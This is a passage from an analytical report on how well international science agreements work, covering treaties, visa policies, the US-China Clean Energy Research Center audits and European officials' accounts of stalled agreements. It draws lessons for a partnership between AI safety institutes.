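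Selection is a serious concern here too. A government is most likely to join a wind agreement when it has wind engineers or is about to spend money on wind power, and either would increase joint inventions even without the agreement. The 90 per cent increase is also a projection for countries that had not joined, which probably had less research in the field than the members and so less to gain from meeting foreign researchers. A large percentage increase can also mean very few extra inventions. If two countries co-invent ten fuel-cell patents in a decade, a 90 per cent rise is nine more.

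Patents are an awkward measure of public research. They cover inventions that someone expects to sell, but not shared data, safety tests or common standards. An AI safety institute would rarely patent its work.

Evidence from China suggests that a science programme can increase joint innovation beyond what wider economic ties achieve. Huang, Li and Xu (2024) studied the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and infrastructure abroad, using data on companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2010 to 2020. They matched companies with similar ones before applying difference-in-differences, and found that the initiative increased joint innovation with participating countries. The effect became significantly stronger after China introduced a plan for scientific cooperation under the initiative.

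But the plan came later than the initiative, and the benefits of new railways, ports and trade take time to appear, so joint innovation might have accelerated in those years even without a science plan. Huang and colleagues also found larger effects among companies whose staff and skills made them better able to use outside knowledge.

The same initiative brought more students to China. Li, Pan and Zong (2026), in *How Does the "Belt and Road" Initiative Affect International Student Mobility*, found that the number of degree students from participating countries rose significantly between 2008 and 2018. They attribute this partly to trade and partly to governments recognising each other's degrees. Some of these students may later write joint papers, but the study did not count papers.

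### Visas and investment treaties

Governments can also encourage cooperation by removing a particular obstacle, sometimes without an agreement. In December 2023 China began letting citizens of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Malaysia enter without a visa for up to 15 days. It later added other countries and did not require any of them to do the same for Chinese citizens.

Cai, Liu and Wang (2025), in *How Visa-Free Policies Fuel International Research Collaboration*, compared 15 countries that gained visa-free entry to China by July 2024 with 66 others. They counted the preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that researchers in each country wrote with Chinese colleagues each month from July 2023 to November 2024. Visa-free entry raised the number by roughly 14 per cent, though the plausible range is wide, from about 4 to 25 per cent. The effect was largest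 for countries far from China and for those with less research of their own. It was smaller and not statistically significant for countries with strong research systems.

Cai and colleagues checked for selection bias in several ways. They found that a country's research output did not predict whether China would add it to the list, and that the two groups' trends did not differ significantly beforehand. When they assigned false starting dates at random 1,000 times, most of the estimates were close to zero. Including countries waiting to join the list in the comparison group lowered the estimate to about 12 per cent.

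The result still calls for caution because the researchers could check trends for only about five months before the policy began. Some of the increase also appeared in the first month afterwards, too soon for most people to visit a colleague, start a project and post a paper. A visit might help to finish a paper already under way, but warmer relations or a late recovery from China's pandemic border closures could also explain such an early rise. In at least half of the monthly observations, a country had no more than one joint preprint with China, which is too few for percentages to mean much.

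One of the checks also seems to contain a mistake. Cai and colleagues replaced their main set of preprints with biology preprints and reported the same effect. The estimate, its margin of error and the model's overall fit all match the main result to three decimal places. Results from two different sets of papers are very unlikely to match this closely, so somebody probably copied the wrong column. The other checks support the main finding.

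Investment treaties are more demanding agreements. Each country agrees to protect the other's investors, both people and companies. If the host government treats these investors unfairly or seizes their property, they can force it into binding international arbitration, often without first going to a local court. *Cross-Border Institutions and the Globalization of Innovation* (Bian, Meier and Xu, 2021) tested whether this protection encourages people in the two countries to invent things together. The data covered 67 million patents, and the main analysis compared pairs of countries, drawn from a set of 150, from 1980 to 2016.

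After two countries signed a treaty, the share of each country's co-inventions made with the other rose by 39.9 per cent relative to the average for all pairs, and the share of joint patent applications rose by 32.5 per cent. The average partner accounts for 0.67 per cent of a country's co-inventions, so a treaty added about 0.27 percentage points. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of other partners, so the total number of international inventions may have risen by much less than 40 per cent. The average pair co-invented fewer than five patents a year.

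Bian and colleagues have unusually good reasons to think the treaties caused the change. Before signing, pairs that later signed followed the same trend as other pairs. Governments often signed for diplomatic reasons that had little to do with technology, and some officials did not understand what they were signing. Former negotiators from the Czech Republic and Latin America recalled that colleagues had believed the treaties were harmless. This reduces selection, because officials who had not thought about a treaty's effects could not have chosen partners on that basis.

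An arbitration ruling in a case against Spain in January 2000 provided a further test. It allowed investors to claim better protections from other treaties that the host country had signed, which strengthened many existing treaties without any new negotiation between governments. After the ruling, the effect of treaties signed before 2000 on innovation increased significantly. A general improvement in relations between two countries would not easily explain an increase that followed a ruling in someone else's dispute.

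A science agreement is unlikely to have the same effect. Investment treaties worked mainly by encouraging joint ventures, alliances and mergers between companies, which had money at risk and wanted protection from foreign governments. The treaties had larger effects where the host country's legal institutions were weaker than its partner's. Researchers at two public institutes in countries with dependable courts have less to fear, and arbitration would not give them a reason to work together.

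Dai and Sun (2025), a Chinese study, measured how strongly the intellectual property terms in 140 trade agreements among 69 economies protected inventions. Co-invented patents increased with stronger protection up to a point, then fell. About 78 per cent of the observations were below that point, so most economies could still benefit from stronger terms. This suggests that negotiators of science agreements have some reason to take care over intellectual property clauses, at least for research that might lead to patents.

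The estimated effects of investment treaties and visa-free entry are not directly comparable, although the first is nearly three times the second. One concerns shares of patents over decades, and the other concerns preprints over a few months. But both policies made a specific change for the people who might cooperate. Visa-free entry let researchers travel without applying for a visa, and investment treaties let companies take governments to arbitration. Many science agreements make no such specific change. An AI safety partnership is probably more likely to produce joint work if it does, for example by letting staff exchange confidential test results or by giving both institutes access to the same model.

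### Enforcement and the wider record of treaties

If binding arbitration makes investment treaties more effective, governments might want to add enforcement to other agreements. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tested whether enforcement makes treaties more effective across several areas of international law. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative studies of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

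Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security mostly had no measurable effect, and a few were followed by worse outcomes. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them.

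Outside trade and finance, the team found that enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Enforcement here means penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's governing body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Before analysing the data, the team had planned to compare treaties by their enforcement mechanisms, according to the published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely that they tried many comparisons and reported the one that happened to show a difference.

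The finding is only a correlation across treaties. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case treaties with enforcement would do better even if nobody imposed a sanction. Combining the studies also adds some uncertainty. Because they measured outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A small effect in a very large study can therefore score higher than a large effect in a small one.

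Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties had larger effects when they were signed than when they were ratified or came into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. If so, a non-binding memorandum could have some of the same influence as a treaty. But selection would produce a similar pattern, since governments already changing their behaviour are more likely to sign, and the change would show up around the time they sign.

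The review covers only treaties among more than two countries, and science was not one of its six policy areas. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of countries seemed to do better, which is mildly encouraging for bilateral agreements, but the evidence was only suggestive. Penalties also address cases where a government gains by breaking its promise, for example by letting its factories pollute while its neighbours clean up. A research partner may sometimes do something similar by withholding data. More often, as European officials told Boekholt, the problem is that nobody has set aside a budget for the work, and threatening to expel a partner from a joint committee is unlikely to secure the funding.

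## Audits and case studies of funded programmes

When a government spends money on an agreement, it creates financial records and project reports that auditors can check. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, has published two such audits. The first, published in 1999 under its former name, the General Accounting Office, surveyed hundreds of science agreements in little detail. The second, in 2016, looked closely at clean energy programmes with China.

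### The survey of 575 agreements

GAO's *Federal Research* (1999) suggests that dormant agreements are rare. It found that seven US agencies took part in 575 international science and technology agreements in fiscal year 1997, and that more than 90 per cent of these led to research projects or related activity.

The figure is high partly because most of the agreements were narrow. Only 54 of them, or 9 per cent, were between the US government and another government. Agencies had signed the other 521 with foreign agencies or international organisations, in many cases presumably because their scientists already had a project in mind. The Department of Energy and NASA accounted for two-thirds of the total, according to the figures in SSTI's *GAO Study of International S&T Agreements Available*. Because so few agreements were between governments, many of those could have been dormant without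 pulling the overall rate below 90 per cent.

GAO also counted an agreement as active even if it led only to consultations among scientists or exchanges of data or staff, although a consultation on its own is not an output. The auditors could not weigh the agreements by cost because the government had no system for tracking what it spent under them. An agreement that supported a satellite therefore counted the same as one that paid for a few flights.

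At NASA, 98 per cent of agreements led to some activity, compared with 61 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research. About 17 of the NIH's 44 agreements therefore led to no activity that GAO could count. A likely reason for the difference is that NASA agreements tend to concern a particular mission, while the NIH mostly fund scientists who apply with their own ideas. Officials told GAO that agreements often led to no activity because one country's scientific priorities changed, or because a partner could not fund projects after negotiations ended.

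A memorandum between two AI safety institutes resembles the agency-level agreements, but a single consultation between the institutes would have passed GAO's test.

### How the clean energy centre worked

In November 2009 Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao announced the US-China Clean Energy Research Center, which operated under the two countries' 1979 science agreement. The centre consisted of teams at existing universities, laboratories and companies, grouped into three consortia. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation* (2011) names the institutions that led them.

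| Consortium | American lead | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| Clean coal | West Virginia University | Huazhong University of Science and Technology, with the research institute of the power company Huaneng |
| Clean vehicles | University of Michigan | Tsinghua University |
| Energy efficiency in buildings | Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development |

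The two countries planned to spend $150 million over five years and split the cost equally, with each paying its own researchers. Much of the money was to come from companies and other partners. The arrangement is clearest for a fourth consortium, on energy and water, which the governments added later. Breaking Energy's *Department of Energy Selects UC Berkeley to Lead Consortium* (2015) reports that the Department of Energy offered $12.5 million over five years, that the American partners would at least match it, and that China pledged an equivalent amount, for a total of $50 million. Three consortia on those terms would cost $150 million, and the US government would pay a quarter of that, or $37.5 million.

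Some of the partners' share was in-kind, which usually means staff time and materials rather than cash. The equipment maker Johnson Controls describes its contributions as "in-kind" in a summary by the buildings consortium, CERC-BEE (2021).

Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University, who has analysed 434 clean energy agreements between China and other countries, considers the centre the most ambitious bilateral climate and energy project any country has attempted with China. Lewis told Alex Wang, in *How to Cooperate with China on Climate*, that presidents and ministers supported the centre, while researchers from both countries jointly chose what to work on in each funding cycle. Both governments paid, so both had a stake in the outcome. Lewis began her career at Lawrence Berkeley, which led the buildings consortium, so she knows this kind of work first-hand but is not an entirely neutral judge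 of it.

### Fifteen products and no targets

The centre started research in 2011. GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016) lists what it had to report five years later.

| Measure | Total, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|
| Researchers supported in both countries | 1,124 |
| Joint conferences, workshops, technical meetings and training sessions | 248 |
| Significant research results | 44 |
| Patent applications | 26 |
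| Products launched | 15 |
| Major diplomatic outcomes credited partly to the centre | 7 |

The products included software that helps buildings use less energy. The list also includes much activity that may or may not have produced results, such as the 248 events, almost one a week for five years.

GAO's main criticism was that the centre had 19 key performance measures but no target for any of them, so nobody could say whether 15 products was a good result. Officials at the Department of Energy replied that the programme was new and that it is hard to predict what research will achieve. That is a reasonable objection to a target for patents, but a weaker one to a target for something managers control, such as the share of projects that involve scientists from both countries. The centre did have a target of 100 per cent for joint projects, but did not treat this as a key measure. Its intellectual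 property rules also allowed a project to count as joint if both countries merely helped to fund it.

Another programme in the audit shows why a benchmark matters. The US Trade and Development Agency, which promotes American exports, reported about $230 million in exports from 24 clean energy projects in China. The completed projects had generated about $36 in exports for every dollar spent, compared with $74 for the agency as a whole. This comparison is a little unfair to the China projects because the agency-wide figure includes older projects that had more time to produce sales. A single feasibility study accounted for almost $135 million of the China total, so an evaluation done before those sales would have been much less favourable.

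Programmes can have targets that are poorly chosen. A State Department climate programme with China aimed to train 900 people and had trained 48 by the end of the 2015 fiscal year. This was not necessarily a bad sign, because officials expected most of the activity to come later. The programme had also already exceeded its target for avoided greenhouse gas emissions seventy times over, which suggests that whoever set the target had little idea what to expect. Trade and Development Agency officials also worried that staff might fund a weak project to help meet a target. GAO answered that a balanced set of measures should prevent this.

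The Department of Energy accepted GAO's recommendation to set targets but took a long time to carry it out. According to GAO's follow-up, the research centre had targets in place by February 2020, in the last year of its second five-year phase. An AI safety partnership could start with a simpler target, such as two joint tests a year by an agreed method. Outsiders could check whether the institutes had met it, and meeting it would depend mostly on the institutes themselves.

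### How much was joint, and how much was new

A count of products does not measure how much the two countries worked together on them. The Dow Chemical Company and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, both American, developed a sprayable sealant that makes buildings more airtight. The centre counts it among its achievements, but the Chinese partners seem to have contributed mainly buildings in which to demonstrate it. By contrast, Dow and two American laboratories worked with partners from ten Chinese universities and research institutes on a reflective roof coating.

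The sealant may have been more typical, at least in the early years. *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration* (Lewis, 2014) found that the centre had generated new intellectual property, but very little of it came from work involving both American and Chinese participants. The World Resources Institute later surveyed leaders and researchers in the coal consortium. Its working paper on the first phase, *U.S.-China Clean Energy Collaboration*, found that administrative, organisational and technical differences between the countries made effective cooperation difficult, and recommended concentrating resources on joint research. The centre had spread its money over more than 80 projects, an average of less than half a million dollars of US government money each on the figures above.

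It is even harder to know which of these results depended on the centre. GAO checked what the programmes had reported and interviewed participants, but it had no comparable group of projects that went ahead without the centre. Audits usually lack such a comparison, so they can establish what a programme produced much more reliably than what would have happened without it.

An association of precast concrete manufacturers wrote that one Oak Ridge project was "beyond our means", which suggests that public money made a difference. But the association benefited from the programme, and its statement is about research at an American laboratory, so a purely domestic grant might have achieved the same. Officials saw the private contributions as a sign of companies' confidence in the programme, but a company willing to pay half the cost of a project might have done some of the work anyway.

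The benefit of cooperation is clearest where one country had data that the other lacked. The coal consortium used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that capture could cost significantly less than researchers had first estimated. In the vehicles consortium, some American and Chinese members agreed to share their battery test data, which saved months of work. Battery tests can take months or years because researchers must discharge the batteries repeatedly under different conditions. The time saved is fairly easy to estimate, since engineers know how long their own tests would have taken. Two AI safety institutes that divided a set of tests between them could estimate their savings in the same way.

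A count of papers would have shown almost none of this. The buildings consortium reported 82 peer-reviewed papers in about a decade, while American and Chinese researchers co-wrote roughly 20,000 papers in 2012 alone.

US officials also said the trust built through the centre and the State Department programme helped Obama and President Xi Jinping reach their joint climate announcement of November 2014, which helped bring about the Paris Agreement. Lewis makes a similar claim in a 2023 book. Years of technical contact plausibly made the negotiations easier. But both governments already wanted to cooperate on climate change, which could explain both the centre and the announcement.

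### Why companies kept their knowledge to themselves

The centre's designers expected disputes over intellectual property, so they required each consortium to agree on a Technology Management Plan before starting work. Participants kept full ownership of intellectual property they had created outside the centre's projects and did not have to license it. They promised to negotiate in good faith over nonexclusive licences for inventions from joint projects. US officials said that earlier American science agreements had not included such a promise. The centre also ran five training workshops and recruited 26 experts to give participants free legal help.

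Eight of the 12 organisations that GAO asked about intellectual property found the plan helpful, and one had used it to settle a disagreement with a Chinese company that wanted an exclusive licence. But American participants shared background intellectual property with Chinese organisations in only 3 of the more than 80 projects.

Distrust of China explains only part of this reluctance. Of the seven companies that discussed the issue with GAO, three had particular concerns about working in China, such as doubts about its legal system. Several said it was risky to share intellectual property with any potential competitor. Seven companies are too few to represent all the participants, but their answers suggest that the plan's legal protections made sharing safer for companies that wanted to share, without giving other companies a reason to start.

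The problem was likely to grow in the second phase, when both governments wanted the centre to bring more results to market. A member of the legal expert group told GAO that sharing becomes riskier as a technology nears the market, because companies have invested more in it. Both vehicle companies that discussed the issue ruled out sharing intellectual property in any joint research programme.

AI safety institutes could face similar reluctance, because they test models that belong to companies, and the developer of a new model has even more to lose than the maker of a sealant. The battery agreement is a more hopeful precedent because its members exchanged test results, which are less sensitive than designs but were still valuable to the other side.

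### How the centre ended

Obama and Xi renewed the centre in November 2014 for a second phase from 2016 to 2020. It continued through Donald Trump's first term, with less attention from senior officials, and closed under Joe Biden. The Department of Energy's record of the centre's founding document, *Protocol between the Department of Energy of the United States of America*, lists the agreement as expired.

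Politics is a better explanation than a shortage of results, since by July 2021 the buildings consortium alone claimed 26 products and 22 software tools. At the Wilson Center's *Book Talk*, Lewis said that when leaders stop signalling that climate cooperation matters, work stalls at lower levels too, even on less sensitive subjects. The five-year funding commitment may have helped the centre outlast the change of president in 2017. By contrast, the Trade and Development Agency, which chose its projects one by one, stopped operating in China in the 2019 fiscal year.

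### Why the Danish centre lasted and the Brazilian one faded

Lewis's book compares the American programme with China's partnerships with Denmark and Brazil. It draws on interviews in six countries and on Lewis's own part in the American and Danish work.

Denmark started an aid programme for Chinese wind power in 2005 and ran a broader one on renewable energy from 2009 to 2014. The second programme helped set up the China National Renewable Energy Centre, a research body on energy policy, in 2012. Danish aid ended in December 2014, but the centre continued. A press release on Mynewsdesk announced a new five-year programme, for which the centre had chosen the Danish Energy Agency and an American government laboratory as partners. Lippolis (2023), reviewing Lewis's book *Cooperating for the Climate*, reports that the centre grew, influenced Chinese policy and became financially self-sufficient.

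The Danish centre probably survived after the aid stopped because the Chinese government had a use for it. It belonged to China's National Energy Administration and studied how the country could move to cleaner energy. Lewis also credits the Danes with coordinating their own ministries and paying attention to what China wanted. In another review, *Cooperating for the Climate*, Yang adds that the Danes' long physical presence in China helped to win support among policymakers. Policy research also avoided many of the intellectual property disputes that worried the American companies.

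Most accounts of this success come from people close to the programme. Wang and Sandholt were the Chinese centre's director general and chief expert. In *China*, an article for the Danish Energy Agency, they say the programme met all its development goals. In another work for the agency, also titled *China*, Delman (2014) reports that a review found the programme a success for both sides.

In 2010, Presidents Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Hu Jintao endorsed the China-Brazil Center for Climate Change and Energy Technology Innovation, a partnership between Tsinghua University and COPPE, the graduate engineering school of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. Dialogue Earth reports that no Brazilian university had previously set up a permanent base for joint research with a Chinese one. Chagas reported on the news site SciDev.Net that Brazil's innovation agency would initially invest almost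 $1 million.

The centre did best in biofuels, where Brazil had both expertise and a large market for trying out Chinese technology. After 2014 Brazil fell into an economic crisis, the government cut funding and the centre's activity tapered off. It still formally exists and may revive. COPPE's *Planejamento Estratégico 2025/2026* (2025) lists it alongside a marine fuel project with Tsinghua and several companies, under a heading about carrying out signed memoranda.

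Denmark had helped create something the Chinese state wanted and could afford to keep. The Brazilian centre relied on Brazilian public money, and when that ran short, nobody made up the difference. However, China was building more and more wind and solar power while Brazil was in recession, so a centre on the Danish model might also have struggled in Rio de Janeiro. The Danish partnership also complicates Lewis's argument for joint funding, because it began with foreign aid. Shared costs may matter less than whether an institution with a secure budget wants the work to continue.

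Yang criticises the book for leaving out failed partnerships, which makes it hard to tell why the others succeeded. Lewis did describe one failure to Alex Wang. Britain planned to work with China on fitting carbon capture to large coal plants and had millions of dollars to spend. It also brought in the European Union, but the projects never went ahead. The money may not have been enough, because such plants cost far more than a research programme.

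## European officials' accounts of agreements that worked and agreements that stalled

Lewis's case studies leave out most of the partnerships that failed. Boekholt's 2019 study for the European Commission covers failures too. The Commission asked officials from each participating country to describe one science agreement that had worked and one that had not. Few other sources compare active and dormant agreements.

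### How the officials chose their cases

The Commission calls this format a mutual learning exercise. Civil servants from several countries compare how they handle the same task, and outside experts write up the results. Each country received two questionnaires, one about a successful agreement and one about a failed one, with similar questions about what the agreement covered, how officials carried it out and why it turned out as it did. In September 2019 the officials spent two days in Bucharest discussing Boekholt's first analysis.

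Boekholt's report gives 15, 16 or 17 successes and 14 or 15 failures in different places. Boekholt's draft from that August had 15 successes from 13 countries. The final report draws on 14 countries, so a late reply probably made it into some passages and not others. The number of participating countries is also unclear, since ERA-LEARN's *MLE on International Cooperation* gives 15 at the start, while ZSI, a Vienna research institute that supplied one of the experts, lists 14. These discrepancies don't affect the main findings, but in a sample this small one or two cases can shift any percentage.

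The officials decided for themselves what counted as a success. Governments had formally evaluated only three of the successful agreements, so most were judged successful based on the opinions of people who helped to run them. The replies were confidential and some officials did not name the partner country, which makes their accounts hard to check. One country with only a few agreements reported that all of them were successful.

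### Shared interest first, money third

Officials most often credited success to mutual interest, meaning that researchers or companies in both countries wanted to work on the same subjects. A good working relationship between the agencies implementing the agreement came second. It helped if they had similar missions, judged proposals in similar ways and had dedicated staff for the work. In Bucharest, officials described good cooperation as being able to phone someone they knew on the other side and discuss problems openly. Political commitment, including budgets, came third, well behind the other two.

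Mutual interest matters because a funding agency can invite proposals but cannot make scientists apply. Some agencies try to gauge demand with panels and surveys, though the people who reply may be those who most want the money rather than those with the right skills. France has a standing network of representatives who report what researchers in their fields want. In many countries, however, seminars and matchmaking events take place only after the governments have signed an agreement.

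One official concluded that collaboration should be "at a sufficiently advanced stage" before two countries sign an agreement. This is sensible advice for an agency that wants to avoid failure, but a government that follows it will sign only where joint work is already under way. Because of this selection problem, cooperation that follows an agreement may not be a result of it.

Unlike most of these agencies, AI safety institutes employ their own researchers. Two institutes that agree on a joint test can assign staff to it without waiting for universities to respond to a call, so a lack of applicants is less likely to stop them. Their working relationship probably matters more, since each has its own testing methods and urgent work.

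In the August draft, Boekholt called political commitment "a necessary starting point", but in the final report she says only that it is very often an important one. She probably changed her view because of the discussion in Bucharest. Some officials said that in their countries, where ministers do not control all the relevant budgets, political backing was welcome but not always essential. A few countries had begun to cooperate with large partners such as China through joint calls between agencies, without any agreement or memorandum between the governments.

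Funding ranks lower than one might expect for a similar reason. Agencies often pay for joint projects from their regular programmes, so officials do not necessarily see funding as a result of political support.

Officials may have left money out of their explanations of success because every successful agreement had some. In each one, the partner country had agreed to provide a budget, while most of the failed agreements had no budget at all. Officials also named keeping up the budgets on both sides as one of the most frequent risks to their successful agreements. The ranking shows which causes came to officials' minds, which may not be the ones that matter most.

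### Joint committees

Joint committees are the clearest difference between the agreements that succeeded and those that failed. Almost all the successful agreements had a joint committee or similar body that met regularly, from once every two years to several times a year. These committees often decided budgets but typically left daily management to the agencies. In one case the committee also chose the projects. Most of the failed agreements had no committee. In about four others, the governments had agreed to create a committee or management team but never got it running.

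| Feature | Successful agreements | Unsuccessful agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Joint committee | Active in almost all cases | None in most cases, and inactive in about four |
| Budget | Partner had agreed to contribute in every case | None planned in most cases |
| Legal form, where known | 9 bilateral intergovernmental agreements, 4 memoranda, 1 multilateral agreement | 7 bilateral intergovernmental agreements, 5 memoranda |
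| Subject | Mostly open to all fields | Almost all open to all fields |
| Partner spends under 1 per cent of GDP on research | 5 of 11 known partners | 6 of 9 known partners |

Officials did not name committees as a critical factor. Boekholt suggests committees matter indirectly, because the regular communication officials did name depends on having a place to meet. Committees are also so common among working agreements that officials may not have thought to mention them.

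A committee may also result from an agreement's success. Suppose researchers lose interest in an agreement and stop sending proposals. Officials then have nothing to review, so they cancel the next meeting. Someone who later finds no committee and no projects might blame the lack of projects on the missing committee, although the researchers' loss of interest explains both. Boekholt recognises this circularity and points out that a committee may stop meeting because politicians have lost interest, an agency is short of staff, or both.

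The link between committees and success is also partly true by definition. Officials mostly judged agreements unsuccessful because nothing had happened under them, and a committee meeting would have counted as activity.

We learn more from cases where the procedures worked but the cooperation still failed. In one, the two sides set up their procedures and launched joint calls, but received too few eligible proposals and ended the agreement. This supports the officials' view that organisation cannot make up for a lack of interested researchers.

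Joint committees can also delay projects. In *Evaluierung der Forschungskooperationen im Rahmen der bilateralen wissenschaftlich-technischen Abkommen und Vereinbarungen* (2013), Schuch, Smoliner and colleagues evaluated Austria's bilateral science agreements, under which these committees help select projects. Applicants waited up to about seven months for a decision, and sometimes longer when a committee could not meet promptly. That would be a serious delay for two institutes that wanted to test a new AI model before its release.

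An active committee is probably best treated as a sign that an agreement is working, whether or not the committee is the reason. It is a useful predictor because, long before any papers or tests appear, outsiders can often find out whether a committee has met. A clause promising a committee is much weaker evidence, since several of the failed agreements had such a clause.

### Legal form, subject and partner

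Legal form made little difference, as intergovernmental agreements outnumbered memoranda among both the successes and the failures. The Commission asked each country for one success and one failure, so the table's count of 9 successes among 16 intergovernmental agreements does not show how often such agreements succeed in general.

Schuch and colleagues concluded that intergovernmental agreements in Austria brought no additional benefit to the research itself, even though they had to go through the cabinet, parliament and the president. They recommended memoranda for most new partnerships, partly because a government can try one out and end it easily if few researchers use it. They made exceptions for countries with complex, hierarchical bureaucracies and for partners with whom Austria wanted larger, long-term cooperation.

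The successful and stalled agreements did not differ in breadth either. Only about three of the successful ones concentrated on particular fields, and some of the failures had the same stated objectives as successes. The difference was that in the successful cases, after signing, officials turned the general aims into annual plans, calls on particular themes or links between existing national programmes. This qualifies the OECD's evidence on energy technology, which favours narrow agreements. A broad agreement does not prevent specific work as long as somebody is responsible for writing the narrower plan.

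Officials rarely credited reciprocity for success, but Boekholt considers it essential because both sides contributed in every successful case. Each country usually paid its own participants. Some officials did not mind if one side spent more, especially on travel, but unequal budgets caused trouble in joint research projects that needed substantial investment from both countries.

Partners with small research systems appear somewhat more often among the failures. In several cases, officials said the partner had too little research capacity to make cooperation viable. But five of the successes involved countries that spent less than 1 per cent of GDP on research, and reclassifying one or two cases would remove most of the difference. Three of the failures involved partners that had recently gone through political or economic turmoil, which could have stopped cooperation whatever their research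 capacity.

Two countries described both a success and a failure with the same partner. These pairs are especially useful for comparison because the partner's wealth, language and general relations with the reporting country were much the same in both cases. One of the failed agreements had no joint committee and too few staff, and the partner was reorganising its institutions. In the other, the two sides understood the aims of their memorandum differently and the intended participants were not interested.

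Boekholt concludes that implementation was decisive both times and the relationship between the countries was not. The pairs support the point about the relationship, but the second failure also involved a lack of interest, not just poor implementation. Better administration might have cleared up the misunderstanding and still not have made any researchers willing to take part.

### Why agreements go dormant

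Officials most often said that agreements stalled because governments had signed them only for diplomatic reasons, often in a hurry and with no clear idea of what the two sides would do together. In two cases, so many ministries and agencies had a say that the agreement became a long wish list that nobody took responsibility for. In another, the agreement was never meant to be followed up. The European Commission noted in its summary of the exercise that, in some countries, foreign ministries had weak working links with the ministries responsible for international research. A research ministry can therefore be left with an agreement it had no plans for.

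Other agreements started with serious intentions but stalled when the partner's priorities changed, its politics became unstable or the two sides could not agree on a budget. In most of the failures, researchers also knew little about the agreement or had little interest in its subjects. It is hard to tell whether this helped cause the failures or resulted from them, because agencies had little reason to publicise an agreement without a budget, and researchers could hardly respond to one they had not heard about.

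An agreement can also go dormant after years of activity. Of the 23 Austrian agreements and arrangements that Schuch and colleagues examined, those with Israel, Italy and Spain were inactive. The agreement with Israel supported 8 to 12 projects a year from 1997 to 2001 and then none. The one with Italy supported 48 in 2002, none in 2003, 25 in each of the next two years, and none after that. All three countries have substantial research systems, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the inactivity.

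Three out of 23 is about 13 per cent, fairly close to GAO's finding that fewer than 10 per cent of American agreements led to no activity. But the Austrian figure probably understates how often agreements fail, because an agreement counts as active if it pays for a handful of trips.

Many officials in Bucharest did not regard dormant agreements as a serious problem. They argued that cancelling one could damage relations with the other country, and that it was better to leave such agreements in place and "kiss them awake if needed". Ministries tended to like this approach because a dormant agreement provides a ready framework if researchers become interested later. Agencies were less enthusiastic because their staff have to keep in touch with the partner and renegotiate the text when it expires, even if the agreement produces no research.

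The argument for keeping dormant agreements depends on how much reviving one would help. Boekholt gives no example of a successful revival, and the joint calls that agencies launched without any agreement suggest that researchers can often manage without one. Austria's projects with Italy resumed in 2004 after a one-year gap, but that may have been only the interval between calls. Keeping an old agreement probably makes most sense where the partner's bureaucracy will not act without one, or where cancelling it would cause real offence.

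Officials were more troubled by governments that repeated the same mistakes across agreements, such as using an unsuitable procedure to judge proposals. To get through a quiet period, they suggested that science counsellors at embassies keep contacts going and that agencies alternate between travel grants and larger joint projects so that something happens every year.

### Modest results and high overheads

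Boekholt found quite a few strong agreements among the successes, but an earlier review, *Basic Principles for Effective International Science, Technology and Innovation Agreements* (Fikkers and Horvat, 2014), called the impacts of European agreements "modest". Existing evaluations showed that the agreements usually increased participation in joint projects, but researchers' mobility rose only slowly and the benefits were often not reciprocal. Many policymakers and scientists did not know that the agreements existed. Many of the texts were also old and too general, because negotiating new ones takes so much effort.

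*Assessment of the Basic Principles for Effective International STI Agreements* (2014), a review led by the consultancy Technopolis Group, more bluntly describes many of the agreements signed by EU member states as "of limited use". The European Commission paid for the review, and the consultants proposed that the EU and its members coordinate their approach to other countries, which would give the Commission a larger role. That is a reason for some caution about their low opinion of national agreements. Their view is still compatible with what the officials said in 2019, because the review considered agreements in general while the officials picked out their best and worst.

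Austria's programme is an example of a modest agreement. It covered travel and living costs for researchers who already had money for a joint project. In 2011 it spent about €471,000 on 240 projects, or roughly €2,000 each, enough for an average of four trips. Schuch and colleagues estimated that the agency running the programme spent at least €80,000 a year on administration and that staff at the research ministry cost another €25,000. Allowing for the ministry's overheads and the foreign ministry's work, they put administrative costs at about 25 per cent of research funds, compared with a usual European range of 7 to 20 per cent.

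The evaluators warned that this ratio should be treated with "extreme caution", because it was high mainly due to the tiny grants. The itemised costs of €105,000 came to about €440 for each of the 240 projects. If the average grant had been €20,000 and the administrative work had stayed the same, these costs would have been only about 2 per cent of the funds. A small AI safety partnership could have a similarly poor ratio, since arranging secure access to a model takes staff time even for a single short test.

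Some of the Austrian effort was nevertheless misdirected. The agency checked every travel claim down to the tickets and corrected many small errors, which took so much time that nobody read the interim reports or monitored what the projects had achieved. The evaluators recommended checking a sample of claims or paying fixed amounts instead.

The programme mostly helped people who were already working together. In a survey of 472 participants, 83 per cent had used the money to deepen or extend an existing partnership. Projects produced an average of 2.8 publications each, and half the respondents later carried out another project with the same partner. The odds of a follow-up project were about two and a half times as high for those who had worked with their partner on earlier projects as for those who had met their partner at the same institution, a pattern the evaluators called "picking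 the winners".

The survey had no comparison group of researchers without grants, and at most about a third of those invited replied. Some scientists told the evaluators in interviews that they would have kept up their foreign contacts anyway, while others said no other grant filled the same gap. The evaluators also traced the joint papers from seven projects that the agency had considered especially promising. In four, the partners had published together before the grant. In the other three, the partners first published together during or after the project, and were still doing so well after it ended.

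## Agreements with their own fund and permanent staff

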